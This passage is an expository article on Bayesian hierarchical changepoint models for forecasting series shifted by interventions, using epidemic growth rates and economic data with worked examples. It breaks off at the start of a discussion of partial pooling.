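# Bayesian hierarchical changepoint models for forecasting series altered by interventions

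## Changepoints, regimes and the forecasting problem they create

A Bayesian hierarchical changepoint model describes a time series whose behaviour shifts at dates, called *changepoints*, that the analyst has to estimate. Epidemiologists fit such models to daily counts of infections, and economists fit them to interest rates and output. *Bayesian* means that the analyst describes every unknown, including the changepoints, by a probability distribution and revises that distribution as data arrive. *Hierarchical* refers to an extra layer in the model, a shared distribution from which the parameter values before and after each shift are drawn, so that past shifts carry information about future ones.

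Many shifts follow an *intervention*, a deliberate outside action such as a school closure or a change in monetary policy. Forecasters usually fit a model to past data and run it forward. This works poorly after an intervention because the earlier data describe a process that no longer operates.

### Why extrapolation fails

Economists met this problem early, in wartime. In *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks*, Castle, Clements and Hendry (2016) cite an October 1941 warning by Shoup, Friedman and Mack that the economic relations of 1935–39 "may not exist at all today". In 1947, Klein asked whether an econometrician would really forecast wartime employment from equations of peacetime behaviour.

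Castle and colleagues argue that structural breaks, the economists' name for changepoints, cause most forecast failures, and that faulty models do much less harm on their own. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a variable *y* moves around a mean θ₀ and responds to several influences *z*ᵢ, each of which moves around its own mean κᵢ:

*y*ₜ = θ₀ + Σ βᵢ(*z*ᵢ,ₜ₋₁ − κᵢ) + εₜ

where εₜ is random noise. A forecaster who overlooks some of the influences loses accuracy, but the errors still average zero, because the missing terms average zero. Now let θ₀ jump to a new value θ₀* just as the forecast begins. Even a forecaster who knew the old equation exactly will make errors that average θ₀* − θ₀, and will go on making them until someone re-estimates the mean. If only the coefficients βᵢ change, the errors scatter more widely but still average zero. The damage comes from the shift in the mean.

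In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas gave a reason to expect such shifts when the outside action is a policy. The coefficients of an economic model summarise decisions that households and firms make based on their expectations. A new policy changes those expectations and then the decisions, so coefficients estimated from earlier decisions go out of date. Lucas concluded that a model can forecast well over the short term and still be useless for predicting what a different policy would do. In an epidemic, the mechanism is more direct. Closing a school removes contacts, which slows the spread of infection.

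### The series and its driver

A series is distinct from its *driver*, the quantity that governs how the series changes. In the early weeks of an epidemic, for example, the series is the number of infections and the driver is the daily growth rate *r*. While *r* stays constant, infections after *t* days are proportional to e^(*rt*) and double every ln 2 / *r* days.

*Inferring change points in the COVID-19 spreading reveals the effectiveness of interventions* (Dehning, Zierenberg and colleagues, 2020) estimated that the growth rate of COVID-19 in Germany fell in three steps during March 2020. The table gives the paper's central estimates and what each implies.

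| Daily growth rate | Infections | Change over one week |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | double in 2.3 days | × 8.2 |
| 0.12 | double in 5.8 days | × 2.3 |
| 0.02 | double in 35 days | × 1.15 |
| −0.03 | halve in 23 days | × 0.81 |

Each fall in the rate is a changepoint, and each period between changepoints, when the rate stays constant, is a *regime*. The three changepoints here separate four regimes. Infections kept rising after the first fall, although at 0.18 it was by far the largest. They began to decline only after the last and smallest fall, of 0.05, because it brought the rate below zero.

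On the day the rate dropped from 0.30 to 0.12, a forecaster who extrapolated the old rate two weeks ahead would have projected a 67-fold increase in infections. The new rate implies a 5.4-fold increase, so the projection would have been about twelve times too high. The forecaster could not have seen the drop that day, because infections appear in the data only after a *reporting delay*. Dehning and colleagues found that a change in the driver took about two weeks to show in the German case numbers.

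### What counts as a changepoint

Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla (2025) define changepoints formally in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification*. For observations *y*₁ to *y*_T, the dates τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_L are changepoints if all observations from one date up to the next come from a single distribution, and the distributions on either side of each date differ. The analyst knows neither the dates nor their number L. A growing epidemic does not quite fit this definition, because the counts climb every day even within a regime. The growth rate driving the counts stays constant within a regime, so the models described here apply the definition to that driver.

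*Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) defines a change as abrupt if it happens instantly or very fast compared with the interval between measurements, and adds that an abrupt change need not be large. A closure that takes full effect over a few days can therefore be treated as a changepoint, especially in weekly data.

An *outlier* is a stray observation, or a short run of them, after which the series returns to its previous behaviour. In *Changepoint Detection in the Presence of Outliers*, Fearnhead and Rigaill (2016) show how outliers can be mistaken for changepoints, using readings from a probe lowered into a borehole. The readings jump where the rock changes, which is what a driller wants to detect, but the probe also malfunctioned occasionally and briefly recorded very low values. A standard method, which minimises the squared distance between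 the data and a fitted level plus a penalty for every changepoint, works well on a cleaned copy of the data. On the raw readings, it cannot distinguish changes in the rock from malfunctions. Fearnhead and Rigaill prove that any method of this type will place two false changepoints around a single reading if the reading is extreme enough, unless the analyst caps how much one observation can add to the misfit. However, the cap sets a minimum length for a regime, and a real regime shorter than that will probably be treated as a run of outliers. Telling outliers from changepoints is hardest for forecasters at the end of the series, where an odd last value may be an error or the start of a new regime, and they need later data to tell which.

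A *turning point* is a date at which the series itself stops rising and begins to fall, or the reverse. The German example has three changepoints but only one turning point. A series can also fall temporarily while its growth rate stays above zero, as daily new cases did when Dehning and colleagues simulated a sudden cut in the spreading rate (the growth rate before subtracting recoveries). New infections on any day equal the spreading rate times the number of people currently infected. If the rate halves overnight, so do new infections, but as long as the growth rate is still positive they then climb again from the lower level, so the dip is not the peak of the epidemic.

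Under gradual *drift* the driver moves a little in every period and no single date marks the change. People who slowly tire of restrictions would push up a spreading rate in this way. Lucas describes a drift model by Cooley and Prescott in which the parameters take a small random step each period:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ξₜ₊₁

where ξ is the random step. Forecasts from such a model lean on recent observations and give distant ones little weight, which suits short horizons. Drift and jumps can also occur together. *Drift vs Shift* (2022) treats them in two stages, first fitting a flexible trend and then looking for jumps in the trend. On simulated data with one true jump and added outliers, the fitted trend stayed fairly smooth except near the jump.

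The last distinction is with a *recurring regime*, which the series leaves and later returns to. The standard example is the regime-switching model of the US economy in Hamilton's *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (2016). Output growth varies around a positive mean in expansions and a negative one in recessions, and the probabilities of moving between the two states are fixed. Based on the official dating of US recessions, growth averages 4.5% a year in expansions, and an expansion has a 95% chance of lasting into the next quarter, which implies an average length of 20 quarters. With recurring regimes, a forecaster has already seen what the next regime looks like, whereas after a changepoint the driver may take a value it has never had before. Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann (2004), in *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks*, treat Hamilton's model as the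 special case in which new values come from a short fixed list. Using such a list makes estimation more efficient if the states recur, but if they don't, the estimates will be wrong however long the series is.

### Priors, posteriors and two kinds of interval

Nobody observes a growth rate directly, so the forecaster has to infer it. A Bayesian analysis starts from a *prior*, the probability distribution of an unknown before the data come in. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data would be under each candidate value. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the distribution of the unknown after the data:

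posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

A Bayesian model treats the date of a changepoint like any other unknown. It assigns each day in the series a prior probability, which the data raise for some days and lower for others.

A *credible interval* is a range that contains an unknown parameter with a stated posterior probability. For dates, Berlind and colleagues add days in order of decreasing probability until the total reaches the required level. If the posterior gives 50% to 15 March, 25% to 16 March, 15% to 14 March and 6% to 13 March, those four days form a 95% credible set. For the last German growth rate, −0.03, Dehning and colleagues report a 95% credible interval from −0.05 to −0.02. This small range in growth rate corresponds to a wide range of halving times, from 14 to 35 days.

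A *prediction interval* is a range that should contain a future observation, such as next Tuesday's case count, with a stated probability. Even if a forecaster knew the growth rate exactly, the interval would need some width, because laboratories report late and every count is partly due to chance. Uncertainty about the rate widens the interval further with each day ahead. After two weeks, daily infections have fallen by half if the growth rate is −0.05, but by only a quarter if it is −0.02. A forecaster who accounts only for these two sources of uncertainty is assuming that the regime lasts. The *coverage* of a set of prediction intervals, the share of later observations that fell inside them, is one check on whether they were wide enough.

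For most of these models, no formula gives the whole posterior, so analysts use *Markov chain Monte Carlo sampling*. The computer moves step by step through possible parameter values, accepting or rejecting each move by a rule that makes it visit values in proportion to their posterior probability. This produces thousands of plausible combinations of dates and growth rates, and the forecaster can run the model forward from each one.

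### Three questions for the forecaster

When did the driver last change, what is its value now, and will it change again before the forecast ends?

The estimated date of a changepoint determines which observations are used to estimate the current rate. A date that is too early includes observations from the old regime, and one that is too late leaves out useful observations from the current regime. Large changes are easier to date than small ones, as Casini and Perron (2018) explain in *Structural Breaks in Time Series*, their survey of the non-Bayesian methods that economists use. Only observations close to the break help to date it, so a longer series locates the break more precisely as a fraction of the sample but leaves the date itself uncertain.

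The estimate of the driver's current value depends mainly on data since the last change. Five days into a regime, there are at most five such observations, and a reporting delay may leave none. The German changepoints were eight or nine days apart, but each took two weeks to show in the case numbers, so the second happened before the first was visible.

The driver may change again during the forecast period, for which no data exist yet. The simplest approach is a *no-new-break forecast*, which assumes that the latest regime lasts throughout that period. Pesaran and colleagues object that a series with past breaks can have more, so they calculate a *composite forecast*, which averages over the chance, date and size of new changepoints. The number of possible dates grows quickly with the number of breaks. Over twelve months, one new break can fall in 12 places and two breaks in 66. Possible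 new breaks matter more over longer horizons. If a regime has a one-in-sixty chance of ending in any given month, it has an 82% chance of lasting another year but only a 36% chance of lasting another five. A forecaster who knows that an intervention is planned can make a *conditional forecast* of what will follow if it happens on a given date.

### From detection to forecasting

Changepoint research began with detection. In 1954, Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, which adds up deviations from an expected level until the total grows suspiciously large. Berlind and colleagues trace the Bayesian approach to Chernoff and Zacks in 1964. Smith published a model of a single change in mean and variance in 1975, and in 1993 Barry and Hartigan found an efficient way to draw from the posterior when there are many changepoints. In 1998, Chib recast the problem as a chain of regimes. In each period,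 the series either stays in its current regime or moves to the next, and it never returns to an earlier one.

*On Posterior consistency of Bayesian Changepoint models* (2021) notes that most of the Bayesian literature is about locating changes in a finished series. The economists' least-squares methods have the same aim. Hamilton finds this awkward for forecasting, since a break treated as a fixed historical fact implies nothing about the next one. Even with Chib's model, in Hamilton's view, it is unclear how to forecast beyond the end of the data.

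In 2004, Pesaran and colleagues added the shared distribution to Chib's chain of regimes and applied the model to US Treasury bill rates. Epidemic forecasters took up changepoints in earnest in 2020, with far shorter series. Dehning and colleagues had only a few weeks of German case counts, and they used the dates of the government's interventions to set their priors for when the spreading rate had changed. They modeled the country as a whole and proposed a hierarchical version for the federal states as a later extension.

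## How the model represents the number, dates and sizes of shifts

A changepoint model needs priors for the number, dates and sizes of shifts. When a series is short and has only one shift, an analyst can work out the whole posterior by hand. Larger models use the same steps.

### One break in eight weekly counts

Suppose a clinic records 10, 12, 9, 11, 5, 4, 6 and 5 cases in eight successive weeks. The counts follow a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of independent events, with a weekly mean that changes from θ₁ to θ₂ after week τ. Each of the seven possible values of τ has prior probability 1/7. Each mean has a Gamma prior with shape 1 and rate *b* = 0.1, which averages 10 and puts 95% of its probability below 30.

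To compare positions without knowing the means, the analyst averages the likelihood over their prior. For a regime of *n* weeks with *S* cases in total, this gives

∫ [∏ e^(−θ) θ^(*y*ₜ) / *y*ₜ!] · *b* e^(−*b*θ) dθ = *b* · *S*! / [(*n* + *b*)^(*S*+1) · ∏ *y*ₜ!]

The result is the *marginal likelihood* of the regime, the probability of its counts when the mean is unknown. A break after week τ creates two regimes, with totals *S*₁ and *S*₂, and their marginal likelihoods multiply:

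*m*(τ) = *b*² · *S*₁! · *S*₂! / [(τ + *b*)^(*S*₁+1) · (8 − τ + *b*)^(*S*₂+1) · ∏ *y*ₜ!]

Koop and Potter (2004), in *Prior Elicitation in Multiple Change-Point Models*, derive this formula for any Gamma prior. Because the prior on τ is flat, the posterior probability of each position is its *m*(τ) divided by the sum of *m*(τ) over all seven positions.

| Break after week | Cases before / after | *m*(τ), relative to week 4 | Posterior (rounded) | Expected cases in week 9 |
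|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 52 | 0.04 | 2% | 7.5 |
| 2 | 22 / 40 | 0.11 | 7% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 31 / 31 | 0.14 | 9% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 42 / 20 | 1 | 61% | 5.1 |
| 5 | 47 / 15 | 0.24 | 15% | 5.2 |
| 6 | 51 / 11 | 0.06 | 4% | 5.7 |
| 7 | 57 / 5 | 0.06 | 3% | 5.5 |

The model gives 39% of the probability to positions other than the break after week 4, which most readers would pick by eye. A break after week 5 is more plausible than one after week 3 because a count of 5 is less surprising in a regime averaging about 10 than a count of 11 is in one averaging about 5.

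The last column gives the forecast for each τ if the second regime continues, which is the posterior mean of θ₂, (*S*₂ + 1) / (8 − τ + *b*). Weighting these forecasts by the posterior probability of each τ gives 5.4 cases for week 9, slightly above the 5.1 obtained by treating week 4 as certain.

### One break or none

So far the calculation has assumed that there is exactly one break. Without a break, all 62 cases belong to one regime of eight weeks, and the marginal likelihood is

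*m*₀ = *b* · 62! / [8.1^63 · ∏ *y*ₜ!]

The *Bayes factor* for one break against none is the average of *m*(τ) over the seven positions divided by *m*₀, which is 2.7. If the two models were equally probable beforehand, the probability of a break is now 73%. This is weaker evidence than the plot of the counts suggests. An analyst who had known in advance that any break would come immediately after week 4 would get a Bayes factor of 11, but having to consider all seven positions reduces it to 2.7.

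The marginal likelihood penalises extra regimes automatically, since each one adds a new mean whose prior includes many values that fit badly. The penalty grows with the width of that prior, so a vague prior on the means acts as a strong prior against changepoints. If the rate *b* is 0.01, so that the prior averages 100, the posterior for the changepoint's position hardly changes, with week 4 still at 60%. But the Bayes factor falls to 0.55, so the same eight counts now favour no break.

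An analyst can pick the model with the highest marginal likelihood or keep several and weight them. The second option, *Bayesian model averaging*, gives the forecast

*p*(*y*_new | data) = Σₖ *p*(*y*_new | data, *k* breaks) · Pr(*k* breaks | data)

In the example, the one-break model predicts 5.4 cases and the no-break model 7.8. With weights of 73% and 27%, the averaged forecast is 6.1.

*Leave-one-out cross-validation* compares the models by how well they predict. The analyst removes one week, computes the probability of its count from the other seven, repeats this for every week and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The one-break model scores −18.7 and the no-break model −20.9, so the one-break model is again better. This method is less sensitive to vague priors because the seven remaining counts already narrow the range of plausible means. With *b* = 0.01, the one-break model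 still scores higher. The drawback for forecasting is that the method uses later weeks to predict earlier ones, which is impossible in a real forecast.

Most models have no closed-form expression for the marginal likelihood, so Pesaran and colleagues estimate it with Chib's method, which rearranges Bayes' rule. At any parameter value, the marginal likelihood equals the likelihood times the prior, divided by the posterior, and all three can be computed from the sampler's output. Pesaran and colleagues fit a separate model for each plausible number of breaks and compare the resulting marginal likelihoods.

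### Chib's chain of regimes

With several breaks, listing every combination of dates soon becomes impossible. Chib (1998), in *Estimation and comparison of multiple change-point models*, avoids the list by giving each date a hidden state *s*ₜ, the number of the regime that the series is in. The probabilities of staying in a regime and of moving on to the next are

Pr(*s*ₜ = *i* | *s*ₜ₋₁ = *i*) = *p*ᵢ

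Pr(*s*ₜ = *i* + 1 | *s*ₜ₋₁ = *i*) = 1 − *p*ᵢ

The last regime runs to the end of the data. Each *p*ᵢ has a Beta prior, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1.

The sampler alternates between drawing the regimes' parameters and drawing the break dates. Given the break dates, it draws each regime's parameters using that regime's observations. Given the parameters, it moves forward through the data to calculate the probability of each regime at each date, then draws a full sequence of regimes backwards from the last date. The work grows with the length of the series times the number of regimes, which is far less than the number of possible combinations of break dates.

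A constant *p* implies that the length *d* of a regime has a geometric distribution:

Pr(*d*) = *p*^(*d*−1) (1 − *p*), with mean 1 / (1 − *p*)

Koop and Potter object that a constant shift probability *p* always makes short regimes more probable than long ones. In a forecast made just after a shift, if *p* is known, the new regime has the same chance of ending in its second month as in its hundredth, provided it has lasted until then.

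Koop and Potter also object to how Chib's model treats the end of the series. The model has a fixed number of breaks, all of which must fall inside the data. The geometric distribution does not guarantee this, so the prior assigns any later breaks to the last available dates. Koop and Potter illustrate the problem with yearly counts of coal-mining disasters over the 112 years to 1962. Under Chib's own settings for a single break, 76% of the prior probability falls on the last possible year. This does little harm in the one-break model, because the data clearly show a break around 1890, but in the two-break model the posterior for the second break has a large spike at the end of the series.

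The spike matters to a forecaster because it makes the current regime extremely short. Koop and Potter averaged the one-break and two-break models to forecast the following year. Under Chib's prior, the probability of two or more disasters was above one third, similar to the forecast of a model that ignored breaks. Under priors that spread the break dates evenly, the probability was about one fifth.

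For the same data, with evenly spread dates, the log marginal likelihood is −206.21 for no break, −176.76 for one and −177.35 for two. The marginal likelihood for one break is about six trillion times that for none, but only 1.8 times that for two. If one and two breaks were equally probable beforehand, the two-break model would keep a weight of 36%, which is too much for a forecaster to drop.

### Regimes of unknown number and length

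Koop and Potter's remedy is to let breaks fall after the end of the data. A model with room for two breaks then covers the one-break case too, since the second may not have happened yet. Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, build a full model on this idea and replace the geometric distribution of regime lengths with a Poisson one:

*d*ₘ − 1 ~ Poisson(λₘ)

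where *d*ₘ is the length of regime *m*. The chance that a regime ends now depends on how long it has lasted. Suppose regimes average 20 quarters. Under the geometric distribution, the chance of a break is 5% in every quarter. With the Poisson distribution and λ = 19, it is practically zero in the first quarter, 0.5% in the tenth and 17% in the twentieth. Just after a shift, then, the geometric model allows for another break almost at once and the Poisson model nearly rules it out. Koop and Potter soften this by treating each λₘ as unknown and drawing it from a shared distribution.

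They model the size of each shift as a random step from the previous regime:

θₘ = θₘ₋₁ + *u*ₘ

The model is the drift model from the previous section if every regime lasts one period, and a model with a few breaks if regimes are long. The estimated regime lengths can fall at either extreme or anywhere between, so Koop and Potter describe their model as approximately nesting both models.

The working paper *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (2004) applies a multiple-changepoint model to quarterly US data from 1947 to 2004. For GDP growth, where only the volatility was allowed to change, the model found about 40 regimes, compared with two in a one-break model and 227 in a drift model. Its volatility estimates were much closer to those of the drift model, with a decline that began in the 1950s, reversed in the late 1960s and resumed later. The one-break model allowed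 only a single step, so it represented this uneven decline as one drop around 1984.

For inflation, where the average, persistence and volatility could all change, the one-break model did worse. It placed its break near the start of the sample and missed the rise and fall of inflation in the 1970s and 1980s. Its forecast for the next quarter was higher than the other two models' forecasts and had a much narrower distribution. The 2007 article reaches the same overall conclusion, that both series have more changepoints than earlier studies had estimated and behave much like drift.

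The estimated number of regimes depends heavily on the prior, so the exact count is unreliable. In slides on the model with data to 2005, Koop and Potter (2006) varied two prior settings for the length of regimes. The estimates ranged from 12 to 78 regimes for GDP growth and from 87 to 191 for inflation. Even the lowest estimates are far above the two regimes that a single break would produce, so the case against a single break still holds.

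### Many candidate dates, most of them unused

Another way to leave the number of breaks open is to treat every date, or a grid of dates, as a candidate and use a prior that makes most changes zero or close to it. With candidate dates *c*ⱼ, the driver is

*r*ₜ = *r*₀ + Σⱼ δⱼ · 1[*t* ≥ *c*ⱼ]

where δⱼ is the change at candidate *j* and the bracket equals 1 from that date onwards. A Laplace prior on δⱼ, sharply peaked at zero with fairly heavy tails, shrinks small changes and leaves large ones mostly intact. The forecasting package Prophet applies such a prior to changes in a trend. Under a Laplace prior, the sampled changes are small but never exactly zero, so the analyst still needs a cut-off to count the breaks.

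Recent epidemic models use on/off indicators, so they don't need a cut-off. The indicator Δₜ equals 1 if the driver changes at date *t* and 0 if it does not. Each posterior draw contains a 0 or 1 for every date. The share of draws with Δₜ = 1 estimates the probability of a changepoint at *t*, and the number of ones in each draw gives a posterior for the number of changepoints. A forecast that uses all the draws therefore averages over that number.

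Huang, Morsomme and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Changes in the Transmission Rate of a Stochastic Epidemic Model*, put changepoint indicators into an SIR model, which divides a population into susceptible, infectious and removed people. Infections occur at rate β(*t*)*S*(*t*)*I*(*t*), where β(*t*), the transmission rate per contact, can change at each changepoint. The prior gives a changepoint one probability if the previous date had no changepoint and another if it did. Setting the second probability lower discourages changepoints on successive dates.

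Huang and colleagues tested the model on a simulated epidemic with only 12 observations and two changepoints. The model gave high probability only to the true dates, with less precision for the second. General-purpose methods that looked for changes in the counts produced biased estimates of the transmission rate β, because the number of infections varies with *S*(*t*) and *I*(*t*) even when β does not change.

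In the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guéckédou, Guinea, they found probable changes in March and August. The reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, fell from 2.25 to 1.08 and then to 0.74. In weekly COVID-19 counts from Duke University in 2021, they found a 4.5-fold drop in the transmission rate between weeks 9 and 10, when the university ordered students to stay in their residences.

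*Bayesian Segmentation Modeling of Epidemic Growth* (Bedi, Xu and Li, 2023) uses indicators to divide an epidemic into successive waves, each with its own growth curve. The prior probability of a changepoint is about 0.001 on an ordinary day. When the number of waves is unknown, a further prior penalises each extra wave, and a *reversible jump* sampler proposes adding or deleting waves as it runs. In 500 days of COVID-19 cases, the model found three changepoints in California and six in New York.

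The method worked best when its growth curves matched the process behind the data. In a simulated example with matching curves, the true changepoints had posterior probabilities of 80% to 90%. In another, which Bedi and colleagues generated from an SIR model, the probabilities for the three true changepoints were 5–10%, 25–35% and 60%.

Two features limit the model's use right after a shift. Each wave must last at least seven days, so the model cannot place a changepoint in the last six days of data. Its forecasts also use only the latest wave's parameters, so they do not allow for new breaks.

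The R package *BayesChange* (2025) detects changepoints in single or multiple series and in SIR epidemics, and can group series that have the same changepoints.

### Using the date of a known intervention

If a government closed schools on a known day, a flat prior on the date wastes information. The analyst can centre the prior on the intervention, as Dehning and colleagues did for Germany, and give it a width that allows for early or late responses:

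τ ~ Normal(*t*_intervention, *w*²)

If the model uses indicators, the analyst instead raises the prior probability of a changepoint on the relevant date. Bedi and colleagues suggest 0.5 or more. Raising it to 0.5 multiplies the prior odds for that day by about 1,000.

In the weekly counts example, suppose the clinic introduced a new hygiene rule at the end of week 4, and the prior gives that position 50% and splits the rest equally among the other six. The posterior probability for week 4 rises from 61% to 90%. Suppose instead that the rule came at the end of week 6, after the counts had dropped, and the prior gives that position 50%. The posterior probability is still higher for week 4 (51%) than for week 6 (18%), because the data can outweigh a prior of this kind.

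A model with a fixed date cannot make such a correction. If the analyst assumes a break after week 6, the estimated mean falls from 8.5 to 5.7, a drop of 2.8. Assuming a break after week 4 gives a drop of 5.4. Huang and colleagues found the same kind of bias in their simulations when they fixed changepoints at assumed intervention dates, and note that the practice is common in epidemic modelling.

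### Steps, ramps and drift

All the models so far treat a shift as a step, but people rarely change their behaviour overnight. Sebastian and Minin (2025), in *Gaussian Process Priors with Markov Properties for Effective Reproduction Number Inference*, expect the reproduction number to vary smoothly, because control measures, new variants and changes in immunity all take time to affect transmission. The three simplest shapes for a driver *r*ₜ are

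- step: *r*ₜ = *r*₀ + δ · 1[*t* ≥ τ]
- ramp over *D* days: *r*ₜ = *r*₀ + δ · min(1, max(0, (*t* − τ)/*D*))
- random walk: *r*ₜ = *r*ₜ₋₁ + εₜ, with εₜ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

A driver such as the transmission rate can change both abruptly and gradually in the same epidemic. *A sequential ensemble approach to epidemic modeling* (2025) simulates an epidemic in which the transmission rate falls from 0.35 to 0.1 in a single day and later rises to 0.29 over 13 days.

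Once a ramp is complete, the choice between step and ramp makes little difference to a forecast, because a step halfway through the ramp produces the same total growth by the end of it, and both shapes then continue at the same rate. The choice matters more during the ramp. Suppose a daily growth rate falls from 0.30 to 0.12 over six days, and on the third day a forecaster who knows the current rate is 0.21 looks two weeks ahead. If the ramp runs its course, infections grow 6.1-fold. A forecaster who treats 0.21 as the new regime expects 18.9-fold growth, about three times the actual figure.

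Steps can still approximate a gradual change well enough to describe past data. Huang and colleagues simulated a second epidemic in which the transmission rate varied smoothly, and their step model still found the late decline at about the right time. However, they tested this on only one simulated series of 12 observations and gave the model the true recovery rate. With enough regimes, a step model can represent a gradual change as a series of small steps, and the 40 regimes in US GDP volatility may be an example of this.

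A random walk has the opposite weakness. *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* applies one to the daily growth rate of infections. The logarithm of its prior contains the term

−(1 / 2σ²) · Σ (*r*ₜ − *r*ₜ₋₁)²

Because the changes are squared, one large change lowers the term much more than several small ones with the same total. The first fall in the German growth rate, for example, was from 0.30 to 0.12. With σ at 0.02, the term is −40.5 if the whole fall happens in one day and −4.5 if it is spread evenly over nine days. Unless the data are very precise, the estimate will therefore show a slope where there was a step. A larger σ would allow the jump, but it would also let the estimate follow noise at every other date.

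*O-MAGIC* (2024) combines the two shapes in a *spike-and-slab* prior. On most dates the driver takes a small random-walk step (the spike). Occasionally an indicator switches on and the driver takes a new value from anywhere in a wide range (the slab). This suits a process with both slow fatigue and sudden closures, but it requires choosing more prior settings.

The results of comparisons on simulated epidemics have so far depended on the shape of change that researchers simulated or expected. *Conditional Inverse Learning of Time-Varying Reproduction Numbers Inference* (2026) reports tests with one or two abrupt changes in the reproduction number, using 100 simulations per scenario. EpiNow2, a widely used package with a smooth prior, blurred the changes, and EpiEstim, another standard tool, lagged behind each one. One established method took a median of six time steps to detect a change,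 while the paper's new method took one and was nearly as accurate overall as the best alternative. Methods that allow sudden jumps have an advantage in these tests, which don't show how the new method would handle a gradual change.

Sebastian and Minin compared several priors for the reproduction number, all of which represent change as drift. An ordinary random walk gave needlessly wide credible intervals. Priors that let the slope drift as well as the level were at least as accurate in retrospective analysis. In real time, one of them was more precise than the random walk and more likely to detect rising transmission. In *Sequential Monte Carlo Squared for online inference in stochastic epidemic models* (2025), a random walk on the logarithm of the transmission rate tracked several simulated waves with a small lag. A lag of a few days matters little for reconstructing the past, but it matters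 most at the end of the series, where forecasts begin.

### The first forecasts after a shift

Evidence for a break builds up slowly over the eight weekly counts. Suppose the forecaster assigns a 50% prior probability to a break somewhere in the data so far and repeats the calculation each week. After the first low count, 5 cases in week 5, the Bayes factor for a break is only 0.66, because a single count of 5 could easily occur by chance. The averaged forecast for week 6 is 8.4 cases, but the clinic records 4. This second low count raises the Bayes factor to 2.0 and lowers the forecast for week 7 to 6.3, close to the 6 cases then recorded. A forecaster who was certain from other information that the mean had changed after week 4 would have predicted 5.5 cases for week 6.

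For epidemics, Johnson and Pedersen (2025), in *Bayesian changepoint detection for epidemic models*, do this kind of updating in continuous time. They transform the numbers of susceptible and infectious people into a new series *X* that follows

d*X*ₜ = βₜ d*t* + σ d*B*ₜ

where *B* is random noise. The transmission rate βₜ is now simply the slope of a noisy line, and there is an explicit formula for the posterior of the changepoint's date. The formula covers dates in the future as well, so it also gives the current probability that no change has happened yet. The authors applied the method to British COVID-19 data and detected changes related to public health measures and the Omicron variant. It needs to know how many people are infectious at each moment, and in a real outbreak that number comes from delayed and incomplete reports.

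Even when the latest value of the driver is well estimated, the prior determines how the forecast continues from it. Suppose the reproduction number *R* was 1.5 last week and is 1.2 now. Sebastian and Minin describe three kinds of drift in log *R*, and each extends the series differently. The table compares them with a step model that places a changepoint between the two weeks.

| Prior for the driver | Central forecast of log *R* after *h* weeks | *R* next week | *R* in four weeks |
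|---|---|---|---|
| Step, no new break | log *R*_T | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Random walk | log *R*_T | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Random walk in the slope | log *R*_T + *h* (log *R*_T − log *R*_(T−1)) | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| Pull towards *R* = 1, halving log *R* each week | 0.5^*h* · log *R*_T | 1.10 | 1.01 |

The first two rows have the same central forecast, but the random walk adds uncertainty every week, whereas the step model keeps *R* fixed until another changepoint. The third row extrapolates the recent fall in *R*. Two weeks of data cannot show whether that fall is part of an unfinished ramp or a completed step. If it is a ramp, the forecast is reasonable for a week or so. If it is a step, the model predicts a shrinking epidemic while the real one is still growing.

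Reporting delays make the choice of prior matter even more, because the model has to estimate recent infections that have not yet been reported. In *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026) point out that a single prior usually controls both how smooth the estimated curve is and where it goes next. Their non-Bayesian method separates these assumptions, so a researcher can keep the same smoothness, try different assumptions about the curve's future path and see which of them the data support.

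## What the hierarchical layer adds

The hierarchical layer gives the regimes' parameters a shared distribution. The analyst estimates its mean and spread from all the regimes together. This distribution replaces a fixed prior for each regime's parameter, which does not help forecast the next shift because data from earlier regimes never change it.

### The levels of the model

Let θⱼ be the size of the shift that began regime *j*, and *y*ⱼ the estimate of it from that regime's own data, with standard error σⱼ. The simplest hierarchical model has three levels:

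*y*ⱼ ~ Normal(θⱼ, σⱼ²)

θⱼ ~ Normal(μ, ω²)

μ and ω have priors of their own

An ordinary prior has the same form as the second line, but the analyst fixes μ and ω in advance. In the hierarchical model, each regime adds information about μ and ω, and through them about every other regime, including future ones.

Statisticians have studied hierarchical models since at least the 1960s. Carlin, Gelfand and Smith (1992), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Analysis of Changepoint Problems*, applied them to changepoint problems. They used the Gibbs sampler, a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo that draws each unknown in turn while holding the others at their latest values. This avoided integrals that had made several such problems impractical to solve. They used the method on regressions, Poisson counts and Markov chains that change partway through.

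Pesaran and colleagues credit Carlin and colleagues for the hierarchical form. In their model of US Treasury bill rates, each month's rate depends on the previous month's:

*y*ₜ = βⱼ₀ + βⱼ₁ *y*ₜ₋₁ + σⱼ εₜ

Both coefficients and the noise level σⱼ change at every break. Their levels are as follows.

| Level | Coefficients | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Regime *j* | βⱼ ~ Normal(*b*₀, *B*₀) | 1/σⱼ² ~ Gamma(*v*₀, *d*₀) |
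| Shared distribution | *b*₀ ~ Normal(*m*, *S*); *B*₀⁻¹ ~ Wishart(*v*, *V*⁻¹) | *v*₀ ~ Exponential(ρ); *d*₀ ~ Gamma(*c*, *d*) |
| Fixed settings | *m* = 0, *S* = 1000 × identity, *v* = 2, *V* = identity | ρ = 0.01, *c* = 1, *d* = 0.01 |

The *precision*, 1/σⱼ², is high when the noise is low. The Wishart distribution extends the Gamma distribution to matrices. When the forecast allows for several new breaks, the parameters of the Beta prior on the probability of staying in a regime have their own priors.

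Two simpler approaches are limits of this model. As the spread ω shrinks to zero, the model approaches *complete pooling*, in which all regimes share one parameter value, so the parameter never changes. As ω grows without limit, the model approaches *no pooling*, in which each regime's parameter is estimated from that regime's data alone and past shifts provide no information about the next one.

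### Partial pooling in numbers

Between these limits, the estimate for a regime is a weighted average of its own estimate and the shared mean:

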